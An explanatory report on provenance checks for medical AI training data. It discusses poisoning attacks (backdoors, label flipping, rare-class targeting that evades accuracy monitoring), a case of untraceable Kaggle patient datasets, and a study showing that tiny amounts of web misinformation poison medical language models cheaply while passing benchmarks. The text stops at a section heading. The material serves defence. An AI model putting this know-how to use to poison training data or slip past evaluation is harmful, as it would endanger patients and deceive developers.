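# Data provenance and source authentication for medical AI training data

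## What source checks are and which attacks they are meant to stop

Medical AI systems learn mostly from data that people other than their developers produced. A program that looks for tumours in chest scans learns from scans that hospitals made to treat patients. A chatbot for health questions learns largely from text that strangers put on the web. Some of these people may supply wrong data, by mistake or on purpose.

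Developers use source checks to find out who supplied their data. *Data provenance* is the record of where a data item came from, who handled it and what they did to it. *Source authentication* means verifying that data really come from the person, device or institution named as their source. *AI Data Security*, joint government guidance from May 2025, recommends both, listing provenance tracking and digital signatures among its best practices for AI training data. The attack that source checks are meant to stop is *data poisoning*, which means deliberately adding or altering training data to make the trained model misbehave.

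### How a medical training set comes together

Training data varies by product. For diagnostic systems, *Generative AI in Medical Practice* (Chen and Esmaeilzadeh, 2024) lists x-rays, CT and MRI scans, patient records with laboratory results, vital signs, demographic details, and expert annotations that give the model answers to learn from. Drug-discovery systems use genomic and protein databases. A virtual health assistant may learn from insurance claims, phone apps and conversations with patients, and a medical research tool may learn from journal articles, preprint archives, public repositories and biobanks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also train on a great deal of internet text that nobody has properly screened.

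Hospitals sometimes help train a shared model. They can send copies of their records to a central developer, or they can use federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and sends the developer only the resulting changes to the model. Federated learning gives patients some privacy, but the developer has less to check because it never sees the records.

Someone could interfere with almost any of these supplies. Chen and Esmaeilzadeh mention spoofed sensors, tampered scanning equipment, edited or wholly generated images, mislabelled genomic sequences submitted to shared databases by malicious contributors, and deliberate annotation errors by experts. Attackers can also interfere later, through the software that prepares the data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which covers AI in general, gives the example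 of a compromised software library that adds noise to images or cuts text short. This damage happens on the developer's own machines, so it can occur even if every supplier is honest.

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, sorts possible attackers by motive and access. Patients supply some of the data, especially in telemedicine, and may want to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a waiting list for surgery. A company that hosts a hospital's machine learning may control the training data or even the model. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive but little access, so they would probably need a partner. Outside criminals usually have no direct access to training data, but many hospitals still run outdated operating systems and image archives with known weaknesses, and a criminal who breaks in can poison the data.

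Clinicians are also on the list, mainly because of billing fraud. Chang and colleagues cite a case in which the US Department of Justice charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The fraud was not aimed at AI, but insurance claims are used to train virtual health assistants. When a clinician bills for a treatment that no patient received, the claim has a genuine sender but false content, so a developer who verified only the sender would accept it.

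### One chest scan, three questions

Suppose a hospital takes a CT scan of a patient's chest. The scanner writes an image file, whose header records the patient, the machine and the time, and sends it to the hospital's image archive (a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS). A radiologist looks at the scan and reports no sign of cancer. Months later, a research team copies the scan from the archive, removes the patient's name, shrinks the image to the size the model needs and turns the report into a label, "no cancer". The hospital uploads the scan and label to a shared repository. A developer downloads them, along with thousands of other labelled scans.

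A scan's provenance is where it came from. A good provenance record lists the hospital, the scanner and the date, as well as the people who removed the patient's name, shrank the image and assigned the label. The record alone doesn't prove where the scan came from, since anyone can type a hospital's name into a file.

Authentication checks whether a file really came from its stated source, such as a hospital. The usual tool is a digital signature, a code made with a private key that lets others verify who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. Authentication can succeed even when the provenance record is poor. For example, a hospital may really have sent a scan but have no record of the outside clinic that made it.

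A tamper check tests whether data, such as a scan, have changed since a given moment. The developer computes the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compares it with a hash that someone recorded earlier. Security specialists usually speak of "data integrity" here, a term easily confused with integrity attacks on models, which are different. RAND's *Data Provenance* relays a software firm's advice to use hashes to verify integrity and signatures to authenticate.

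A tamper check can only detect changes made after the first hash is recorded. If the hospital records the hash at upload, a match shows that nobody altered the file after upload, but the check misses an edit made in the archive a month earlier. Legitimate work can also cause false alarms. Removing the patient's name or shrinking the image changes the file, so its hash no longer matches the one from the scanner. Somebody has to record a new hash after each such step and note which old file the new one replaces.

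Chen and Esmaeilzadeh describe an image-scaling attack, in which the attacker alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, but the change becomes visible to the model once software shrinks the image. A radiologist who inspects the full-size scan would approve it. If the attacker edits the image before the hospital signs it, the scan will also pass the signature and hash checks.

Even with good answers to all three questions, the developer does not know whether the content is true. A genuine, unaltered and fully documented scan can still have a wrong label, either because the radiologist missed a tumour or because the person who assigned the labels maliciously changed "cancer" to "no cancer". A malicious labeller is an *insider*, an attacker with legitimate access, so their data pass authentication.

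### What poisoning can do to a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is meant to give specialists a common vocabulary. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data, by inserting new samples or modifying existing ones. It then divides attacks by the attacker's goal.

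In an *integrity attack* the attacker wants particular wrong outputs from a model that otherwise seems to work. These outputs may concern a few chosen cases or a whole group of patients, and they may depend on a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues were the first to build a backdoor by poisoning training data. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. Nwadike and colleagues later planted a similar backdoor in a system that recognises diseases in chest x-rays. A backdoor attacker needs access during training to plant the behaviour, and again afterwards to put the trigger into the images that the finished model receives. A source check on training data can therefore defeat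 the attack by blocking the first step alone.

In an *availability attack*, the attacker degrades the model until it is useless. In an early example, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from ordinary messages, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Medicine has few studies of this kind. In the literature that Chang and colleagues surveyed, only 8.2% of studies dealt with the availability of models, while 43.8% dealt with adversarial examples. Checks on training data would not stop adversarial examples, which are inputs manipulated to fool a finished model.

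In *label flipping*, the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, as the malicious annotator did with the chest scan. The technique can serve either goal. Ruining a whole model may require flipping a large share of the labels, but a few flipped labels can be enough to change the model's answer on a few chosen cases. Attackers who cannot change the labels can instead use *clean-label poisoning*, in which they alter the images and leave honest experts to label them correctly.

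Developers can notice availability poisoning much more easily than targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues write that developers can usually detect availability poisoning by watching standard measures such as accuracy, which fall sharply. They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Part of the difference is that an attack on a rare disease can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the disease makes up a share *q* of the test cases, and poisoning reduces the proportion of those cases that the model gets right from *r* to *s*. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by *q* × (*r* − *s*), which can never exceed *q*. With 100 cases of the disease among 20,000 test scans, *q* is 0.5%, so the model could go from finding every case to missing every case and its accuracy would drop by only half a percentage point.

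*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of another field, makes this point formally: poisoning of rare classes, such as rare pathologies, can stay invisible to anyone who monitors overall accuracy, whatever the model's design. The paper also reports that a backdoor attack on a rare class succeeded as often without the trigger as with it, so it was in effect plain label flipping. If the same holds for medical images, which one study of a different field cannot establish, an attacker who wants a model to mishandle a rare disease has little need for a trigger.

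"Availability" also has an older meaning in computer security, where a service is available when people can reach it. An attacker who floods the service with requests or locks its files attacks availability without touching any training data. Chen and Esmaeilzadeh use the word in both senses. They write in one passage that poisonous data make a model "useless and thus unavailable", and in another they describe availability attacks as denial-of-service attacks that flood a health chatbot. Source checks are relevant only to the poisoning, because a record of where training data came from cannot keep a chatbot online during a flood of requests.

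### The recommendation of 2024

In a Viewpoint article, which argues a position rather than reporting an experiment, Chen and Esmaeilzadeh advise health care organisations on how to collect data safely. They write that "data provenance and authentication metrics" can keep an organisation from collecting data from untrustworthy sources, that detection and filtering can find and remove poisoned data, and that data standardization improves the quality of collection. They call these measures the frontline defence and conclude that they "can prevent integrity and availability attacks" during data collection.

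The passage's conclusion covers all the measures together, so it does not imply that source checks are enough by themselves, although a hurried reader could take it that way. If an organisation authenticates its sources, filters its data and suffers no poisoning, the filter may be the reason.

A bigger problem is that the passage does not define the metrics. A metric should produce a number or at least a verdict, but the passage does not specify what to count, on what scale, or which result should lead an organisation to refuse a dataset. The article's separate section on risk assessment metrics lists authentication among several security objectives, also without a scale or threshold.

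Chen and Esmaeilzadeh cite *Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey by Hu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) in ACM Computing Surveys, for these measures. According to their summary earlier in the article, the survey divides the life of an AI system into five phases and lists "data sanitization and data government" as the defences for data collection. Sanitization means cleaning data, and "government" presumably means governance, the rules by which an organisation handles data. The summary contains no provenance metric. It places data poisoning in the training phase, where the defences are techniques for identifying and removing poisoned data, along with more robust models. Judging by this summary, the survey's main defence against poisoning is filtering, and Chen and Esmaeilzadeh seem to have added the emphasis on provenance and authentication themselves.

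Vassilev and colleagues claim less for source checks. For availability poisoning, they recommend that developers sanitize the data first, and add that provenance mechanisms and tamper checks may protect the dataset afterwards. This order makes sense because protecting a dataset before cleaning it would also preserve any poison already in it. For targeted poisoning, they list the same mechanisms, along with access controls and data validation, as ways to reduce "some of the risks". They also cite an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for attacks on a subpopulation, which in a hospital might be all patients of a certain age with a certain condition.

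There is still good reason to think that source checks could work against both integrity and availability attacks, because those categories describe the attacker's goal, while a source check examines how the data got in. A developer who rejects a file for its false signature blocks it whether it contains a backdoor or random noise. But an insider's file passes the check in either case, and the developer will probably notice the noise in the accuracy figures but may never notice the backdoor. The recommendation's usefulness to a hospital therefore depends on how many of its likely attackers are outsiders and on what the hospital takes "metrics" to mean.

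### Four ways to measure a source

At least four kinds of measure could fill the gap, and a developer learns something different from each.

| Measure | What the developer learns | Form of the result | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation checklist | Whether someone has written down the data's origin and handling | Number of items answered | False entries, and true entries about bad data |
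| Cryptographic check | Whether the holder of a certain key vouched for exactly these files | Pass or fail | Anything that the key holder signs |
| Reputation ranking | Whether other people consider the source reliable | Rank or score | Bad data from a respected institution |
| Measured effect on the model | Whether the model does better with the data than without them | Change in accuracy or a similar figure | Harm to cases that the test set hardly contains |

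A documentation checklist is the source check that takes the least work. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, contains items on data sources that could serve as one. Counting the answers can mislead, because a dataset with 19 out of 20 scores well even if the missing answer is the name of the hospital.

Three Microsoft researchers, Stokes, England and Kane (2021), propose a cryptographic check in detail in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They use cryptography to ensure that the training data are the ones the source supplied, and contrast this with defences that use machine learning to detect poisoned data. Of the four measures, this is the only one that comes with its own threshold, because a signature is either valid or not. For the same reason, it is hardly a metric in the ordinary sense.

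A reputation ranking is the closest match to the phrase "untrustworthy sources" in the recommendation. People already rank sources informally when they prefer data from a university hospital to data from an anonymous upload. But a ranking rates whole institutions, so it can miss individual poisoned files from a reputable one. It also encourages *laundering*, in which doubtful data gain credibility when a respected source copies, cites or republishes them.

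The measured effect is the only one of the four for which the developer looks at what the data do. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method of this type, RONI, by Nelson and colleagues, who test each sample and leave it out if the model's accuracy falls when they add it. A developer could treat a hospital's whole contribution in the same way:

effect of a source = accuracy with its data − accuracy without its data

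If the result is negative, the developer has a reason to exclude the source or at least investigate it. But a source that does harm only on a rare disease can still get a positive result. In the example of the 20,000 test scans, a hospital's data could make the model miss every case of the rare disease and lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, which the hospital's good data on common diseases could easily outweigh. To detect this, the developer would have to measure the effect separately for each disease, with enough verified cases of each to test on.

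If the annotator in the chest-scan example flips the labels of forty cancers before the hospital signs its upload, the checklist is still complete, the signature is valid, and the hospital has an excellent reputation. Only measuring the data's effect on model accuracy could reveal the flipped labels, and only if the developer's test set contains enough cancers of the same kind. If an outsider instead replaces the hospital's files in the repository, the signature check fails at once, even if too few scans were replaced to change any accuracy figure.

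Averaging the four results into a single source score would therefore be a mistake. An average would make a dataset with perfect documentation and an invalid signature look partly trustworthy, even though the invalid signature may mean that the documentation describes different files.

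## Two public patient datasets that nobody could trace

A documentation checklist takes the least effort of the four ways to measure a source. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) used such a checklist to examine a stroke dataset and a diabetes dataset on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anybody can upload data for others to download. They could not establish where either dataset came from, or whether the people in it existed. By then the two datasets had supplied data for 125 published studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition.

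Kaggle is largely a place to practise machine learning, with competitions and datasets that students use to try out their skills. It has more than 550,000 datasets and 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, came across Kaggle while looking for data for his thesis. In Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, he recalls wondering where the files had come from and searching without finding an answer.

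The group picked these two datasets because they were large and public, had no clear provenance, and appeared often in peer-reviewed papers. Selecting datasets this way is good for finding a serious case, but it can't show how common such cases are.

Much of the public information about the uploaders comes from ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian article that relays an April 2026 news story in Nature.

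| | Stroke dataset | Diabetes dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | A data scientist in Spain | A data engineer in India |
| Claimed number of people | 5,110 | 100,000 |
| Stated origin | A confidential source | None: the uploader declined to name it, citing privacy rules |
| Prediction models built on it | 104 | 21 |

*Stroke Data*, a web page that reproduces the description of the stroke dataset, lists columns that include heart disease, marriage, type of work, average blood glucose, body mass index and smoking. A notice below the list states that the source is confidential and that the data are for educational use only. The next line is a request that anyone who uses the data in research credit the author, so the uploader seems to have expected researchers as well as students to use it.

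### Nine questions about origin

The Kaggle study took its nine-item provenance checklist from TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, drew up 65 candidate items from earlier guidelines and from reviews of what published studies tend to leave out. They then asked a panel including researchers, clinicians, journal editors, regulators and patients to rate each item from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". The final guideline has 27 items. Gary Collins, who led that work, is also one of the Kaggle study's four authors.

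The two hosts of a podcast, an AI researcher and an emergency physician, went through the test in Code & Cure's *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*. In their loose paraphrase, which need not match the nine items one for one, it covers:

- the source of the data, such as a randomised trial, a cohort or a registry
- how well the data represent the patients for whom the model is meant
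- the dates on which collection started and ended
- the setting, such as a hospital or a general practice
- the participants and their demographic details
- any processing and quality checks before release
- the outcome that the model is to predict
- the size of the study
- the handling of missing values

Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT's (2026) announcement of the study. In the stroke dataset, a 1 in the last column means the patient had a stroke, but the description omits who diagnosed the stroke and whether it happened before or after the other measurements. A developer needs to know the order because, if nurses measured blood glucose after the stroke, the model may learn how a stroke affects blood glucose, which doesn't help predict one.

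### What the numbers themselves looked like

A blank checklist shows only that nobody recorded the origin, so the group also looked for patterns that real patients would be unlikely to produce.

The first oddity was how complete the data were. Real medical tables are full of gaps because people miss appointments and drop out of studies, and clinics forget to weigh them. Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, became suspicious of the stroke dataset because almost nothing was missing. This sign is a little weaker than it sounds, since the dataset's description includes an "Unknown" category for smoking, which means some information was missing but labelled instead of left blank.

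The diabetes dataset looks worse. ERR Novaator reports that its 100,000 supposed patients had only 18 different blood glucose values between them. The hosts of Code & Cure add that these values were not strongly associated with haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects a person's glucose level over about three months. People with a high A1c should tend to have high glucose on the day as well. The dataset also contained thousands of duplicated observations, though some could result from having so few values to combine.

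These signs don't quite prove that someone made the patients up. An uploader could have removed every patient with a missing value, which would explain the completeness, or rounded the glucose readings to protect privacy, which would explain the 18 values. Rounding does not easily explain the weak link between glucose and A1c. Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026) quotes Nature's report that the oddities led Barnett and his colleagues to suspect fabrication. In the published study, Gibson and colleagues conclude more cautiously that nobody can verify either dataset's authenticity. They add that nobody should use the datasets to inform research or practice. That recommendation holds whichever explanation is right, because a developer who doesn't know how someone altered a dataset can't correct for the alterations.

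Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Developers usually train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. With a file of unknown origin, this measures only how well the model predicts other rows of the same file. If a simple program generated the rows, a model could learn the program's rules, score very well and be useless for real patients.

Duplicates push the score up further. Suppose that a share *d* of the test rows have exact copies among the training rows and that the model gets all of those right. If it also gets a proportion *a* of the remaining test rows right, then

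reported accuracy = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *a*

With *d* at 5% and *a* at 80%, the reported accuracy is 81%, which is a small distortion. The shared origin of the training and test rows matters far more, and removing duplicates would not fix it.

Developers can see the drop in accuracy caused by availability poisoning only if they test the model on unpoisoned data. When the training and test data both come from one untraceable file, a worthless model can look like a good one. This weakens the reassurance from Vassilev and colleagues that falling accuracy usually reveals this kind of poisoning.

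### How far the files travelled

The 125 studies came from 32 countries (the February 2026 preprint counted 124 studies). The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations, so the common defence that such papers only compare algorithms, and that nobody meant the results for patients, isn't true of most of them. It may be true of the paper by M. Karpagam, a computer engineer in India who used one of the datasets. She told Nature that developers often test their frameworks on public data and that her group had not planned to draw clinical conclusions.

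Some authors also built eleven of the models into tools for a computer or phone. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when the study came out. A medical device patent cited another model, and Retraction Watch traced the patent to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California.

Gibson and colleagues count three models with evidence of use in clinical practice. This is the most alarming figure in the study and the least certain, since the evidence appears to consist of what the models' developers wrote. According to Retraction Watch, one article stated that a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, another claimed that its model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and a third group said it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. A plan to use a model is weaker evidence than a record of its use. ERR Novaator mentions a trial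 on a small group of patients at a heart clinic in the United States, but elsewhere in the same article puts the second hospital in Spain. There is no overview of harm to patients or of how many clinics use these models. A clinic that adopted a stroke calculator from a published paper would have had little reason to ask about the Kaggle data behind it.

### Laundering through citation

The stroke dataset gained credibility with each use, although nothing about it had improved since its upload. Its source was confidential, but once a journal had published a model built on it, other researchers could cite a peer-reviewed paper instead of an anonymous upload. The models then appeared in 86 review articles, whose readers were even further removed from the original file. Barnett told Retraction Watch that this had a laundering effect, because few people go back to look at the data once a paper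 is part of a meta-analysis.

Papers that reuse a dataset can also make it sound better documented than it is. *Benchmarking Ensemble Machine Learning Algorithms for the Early Prediction of Stroke* (2026), a January preprint that uses the 5,110-record file, has the phrase "imbalanced clinical cohorts" in its full title. A cohort is a group of real people whom researchers follow over time, and nobody has shown that the file contains one.

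Some authors defended the data by pointing to this popularity. When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of one of the papers, replied with 25 other articles that used the same dataset. He argued that its continued presence in the literature showed that researchers accepted it. But all 25 groups could have downloaded the same file without checking it, so their use of it is no further evidence that the data are genuine. The journal, Scientific Reports, retracted Ramzan's paper in April 2026.

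Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a stranger example from July, a new preprint whose authors justified using the stroke dataset because more than 100 research articles had used it. They took that number from Barnett's own work, which presents those articles as evidence of a problem.

Some papers named a more credible source for the data than the uploader had. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh. One credited "prestigious healthcare organizations", including the World Health Organization, one credited clinical volunteers, and one credited electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. These accounts contradict one another, so most of them must be wrong. Barnett called most of the authors liars, though some may have copied a guess from an earlier paper and so made it look established. Either way, someone who read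 only one of these papers would have found a plausible source for the data.

Copies make the data even harder to trace. *Stroke Prediction Dataset*, an entry in the data repository IEEE DataPort, has the same notice about a confidential source. If Kaggle deleted its version, researchers could still find a copy on IEEE DataPort, at an address that looks more academic.

Journals have started to retract some of the studies. When Retraction Watch asked in May, Springer Nature had retracted three of its eleven papers and was investigating three more. Elsevier, with nine papers, said it would look into the matter, and MDPI, with eleven, said it was already investigating. By 10 July, QUT counted seven retractions, less than 6% of the 125 studies. Scientific Reports in effect checked provenance only after publication, retracting its three papers because the authors could not provide information about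 the provenance or accuracy of their data. The journal did not accuse anyone of inventing patients in its retraction notices.

### The celebrity photographs

After the preprint appeared, Gibson searched Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke" and quickly found a different sort of dataset, a folder of face photographs named "droopy". A December 2025 paper in Scientific Reports describes a model trained on this folder and a second image dataset to detect strokes in real time. A drooping face is a common sign of stroke. The uploader claimed that the folder held 1,024 images of "different patients".

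Several of the people pictured were film stars. Barnett recognised Sylvester Stallone, once in costume as Rambo and once on a red carpet, as well as George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, who each appeared more than once. Using reverse image search, which finds other places on the web where a picture appears, he and Gibson found that many of the remaining images showed Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that can be mistaken for a stroke. Some images showed children and infants.

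Photographs of Bell's palsy labeled "stroke" affect a model in much the same way as label flipping, in which an attacker deliberately mislabels training data. The model learns to call a different condition a stroke, and a test on the same folder will count the mistake as correct. This can happen without malice, since whoever assembled the folder may simply have searched for pictures of drooping faces.

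Scientific Reports retracted the paper on 29 June. According to the retraction notice, as reported by Retraction Watch, nobody could verify the dataset through its original source anymore, it seemed to contain identifiable faces without information about ethical oversight, and it was unclear whether anyone had confirmed the diagnoses. The editors also removed the article's text to protect the people in the pictures. The journal later retracted two more papers, both over public datasets of unconfirmed provenance.

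The folder stayed on Kaggle for longer. Barnett had told the company that the folder was "scientific nonsense", without success. He then matched four of the photographs to an old paper in the Journal of the Canadian Dental Association. Some apparently showed a minor, whose doctors had obtained consent only for publication in that journal. Barnett alerted the journal, which requires written permission for reuse, and it complained to Kaggle. By July, Kaggle had removed the dataset for copyright infringement. The page now shows an error message with no explanation, and a Kaggle representative did not answer a question about how a dataset's users learn of its removal. At least two other papers published in 2026 had used the dataset.

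Source checks should include reverse image search, which is free and, unlike a checklist, doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty. It works only on pictures that are already online, so it would not help with an unpublished scan or a table of glucose values.

### Kaggle's answer

A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on its users to describe their data and its provenance. The spokesperson called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" and said such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not medical decisions. The spokesperson also said the stroke and diabetes datasets did not break the terms of service. When Gibson reported his concerns, a representative replied that the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data and that it was unclear what response he wanted. Gibson told The Medical Republic that Kaggle had "washed their hands" of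 the issue.

Kaggle has a reasonable case. An invented table of patients is a good exercise for students, and the stroke dataset came with an educational-use notice that some researchers chose to ignore. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician at KU Leuven who helped develop TRIPOD+AI, accepts that repositories can't control how people use their data, and wants them to improve the documentation instead. Gibson and colleagues want repositories to require provenance information, and QUT reports that they also want the two datasets removed.

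The weak point in Kaggle's answer is the labelling. If the stroke dataset is synthetic, its page should say so, but "confidential source" suggests real patients. If nobody at Kaggle knows whether it is synthetic, highlighting synthetic data won't help, because only the uploader could label it. Uploaders also have some reason to prefer the more impressive description, because Kaggle rewards uploaders of popular datasets with rankings and badges, which Barnett says people may put on their CVs.

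Nobody yet knows how many other datasets are like these. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets. He told Retraction Watch that the audit is meant to show whether this is an enormous problem or his team just happened on a few odd ones.

### The merged scans of the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic had already shown that developers can lose track of data even when the patients are real. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues examined in detail 62 studies of models that read chest x-rays and CT scans. They judged none of the models fit for potential clinical use.

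Roberts and colleagues criticised "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from several existing datasets and release under a new name. Suppose one team publishes a collection of COVID-19 x-rays, and a second team merges it with two others. A developer who trains a model on the first collection and tests it on the merged one believes the test is independent, but some of the test images were also used for training. This overlap raises the model's score, as the duplicated rows on Kaggle did. They also criticised the use of x-rays of young children with pneumonia as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19, because a model could do well on such data by telling children from adults.

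Every hospital in such a chain might be honest and every scan genuine. The harm comes from losing the record of which datasets include others, or of who the scans show. Cryptographic hashes can identify exact copies, but not the resized or converted copies that merged collections often contain.

People still merge datasets in this way. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combines three public Kaggle datasets on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions into 143,960 "patient records". If the stroke part is the file that Gibson and colleagues examined, its untraceable rows are now published under a new name in a new location. A developer who trained a model on the old file and tested it on the new one would then be testing it on some of its own training data, repeating the mistake of 2020.

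### What the score is worth

The nine-item checklist has advantages as a metric. It produces a number, which the 2024 recommendation never specified. It needs no access to the model and no special software, and a careful reader can apply it to a dataset's web page before downloading anything. Both Kaggle datasets scored zero, so any threshold above zero would have ruled them out.

Choosing that threshold is harder. Gibson and colleagues applied the test only to two datasets they already suspected, so their results can't show how often a genuine dataset would fail, which could be often. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a systematic review, found notably low adherence to the TRIPOD guidelines among COVID-19 models, particularly in the Methods and Results sections, and lower adherence for machine-learning models than for conventional ones.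 Since researchers normally describe their data under Methods, a developer who required all nine answers might reject a lot of real patient data along with the invented data. Requiring only one answer would admit any dataset whose uploader had typed a date.

TRIPOD+AI was designed to help honest researchers report their work completely, but a dishonest uploader can complete the form just as easily. Peer reviewers accepted papers that credited the stroke data to Bangladesh, to volunteers and to McKinsey, which shows how little effort it takes to give a false origin. If the Spanish uploader had written "three hospitals, 2015 to 2018, adults over 40" instead of "confidential source", the score would have gone up without making the data more reliable.

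Giving a false answer is riskier for an uploader than leaving a blank, because a reviewer can ask the named hospital whether it supplied the data. A signed manifest would be stronger evidence, since the hospital itself would have to vouch for the files. The checklist works best when somebody verifies the answers. In the Kaggle case, there were no claims to verify, and almost nobody tried to check where the data came from.

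The case shows that a stranger could upload a medical table without naming a source and have it reach 125 studies, at least one patent and perhaps a few clinics. That doesn't make it an example of data poisoning, because nobody has shown that either uploader wanted a model to misbehave. Even a wholly invented table would not be poisoning if its maker meant it for students. But an attacker could have taken the same route, and would have had every reason to fill in the form and avoid leaving clues like the 18 glucose values.

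## False medical claims in text collected from the web

An attacker can get false medical claims into a chatbot's training text without uploading a dataset, by publishing them on the web. Developers of large language models collect text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. They usually know little about a page beyond the site it came from, so the obvious source check is to rank sites by reputation and take text only from the better ones.

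In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested what happens without such a check. They mixed false medical articles into a public text collection, trained language models on it and checked the models for damage.

### Sorting a text collection by who can add to it

Alber and colleagues examined The Pile, a collection of 22 text datasets. For each dataset, they asked whether a stranger could get misinformation into it if somebody compiled it again today. They called a dataset "stable" if people vetted its contents, for example through peer review or government checks, and "vulnerable" if they did not. They classified fifteen datasets as stable and seven as vulnerable.

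| Dataset | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | Stable | The US National Library of Medicine regulates them |
| Wikipedia | Stable | Its editors police one another |
| Project Gutenberg (books from before 1919) | Stable | Nobody can corrupt books that old |
| Books3 (books from a file-sharing site) | Stable | Members voted on uploads and usually needed an invitation to join |
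| Common Crawl (web pages) | Vulnerable | Many of the sites have unverified origins |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | Vulnerable | Votes on Reddit are the only quality control |
| YouTube Subtitles | Vulnerable | Any user can upload a video with any subtitles |

AMPLYFI, a market-intelligence company, says in its summary of the study that 27.4% of medical concepts came from vulnerable datasets. The two PubMed datasets supplied most of the concepts, but many also came from Common Crawl.

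This two-grade reputation ranking measures how easily a stranger can add text, not how accurate the text is. A medical textbook from 1910 gets the better grade because nobody can tamper with it, although Alber and colleagues acknowledge that its advice may be outdated. Some of the grades are debatable. Votes by members of a file-sharing site counted in favour of Books3, while votes by Reddit users were not enough to earn OpenWebText the better grade. Wikipedia could have received either grade, since anyone can edit it and vandalism of its less popular articles may go unnoticed.

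### What a thousandth of a percent did

The attack covered three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The team picked 20 topics from each, and The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, according to TechSpot. The team added no false articles about some of the topics, which served as controls. It trained seven models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for six of the models, and the seventh was trained without them.

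To measure harm, the team gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as a disease name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let the model continue. Reviewers then read hundreds of passages from the clean and poisoned models and judged whether they could harm a patient. This takes much longer than an automatic test, but the reviewers see the same kind of text a patient would.

The poisoned models wrote more harmful passages on the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted. The team then reduced the amount of poisoned text. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the smallest share that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001% of the training text. At that level, over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. A clean model of that size also makes medical mistakes, so some of those errors probably had nothing to do with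 the poison, and the evidence for the attack is the increase over the clean model.

The 4-billion-parameter models were trained on 104.7 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Of that total, 0.001% is about 1.05 million tokens, or about 1,750 articles at the average length of 600 tokens. LLaMA 2 is a much larger model, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Alber and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 40,000 articles for it, which would cost under $100.

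### Why the usual tests missed it

This was an integrity attack because the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, and a developer who relied on those scores would have released them.

The format of the benchmarks is one likely reason. They consist of multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams, and the model gets a question right if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than the others. These tests don't show what the model would write if it had to complete a sentence about a drug's risks without options to choose from.

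The benchmarks are also small. One has 272 questions, so three wrong answers about a poisoned topic would lower a model's score by only 1.1 percentage points. Chance alone can move a score on a test that size by two or three points.

A third reason may be that the models are too weak. A model with 1.3 billion parameters probably does little better than guessing on a medical licensing exam, so poisoning can't lower its score much. If so, the same benchmarks might be more sensitive to poisoning in a stronger model, though the first two problems would remain.

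In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend newer benchmarks that test clinical reasoning, such as OpenAI's HealthBench. They argue that a poisoned model may answer a single exam question correctly, but that its faulty logic is much more likely to show when it plans a patient's treatment over several steps. This is plausible, but the article is a Viewpoint and does not report a trial with poisoned models.

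### Checking each claim against a knowledge graph

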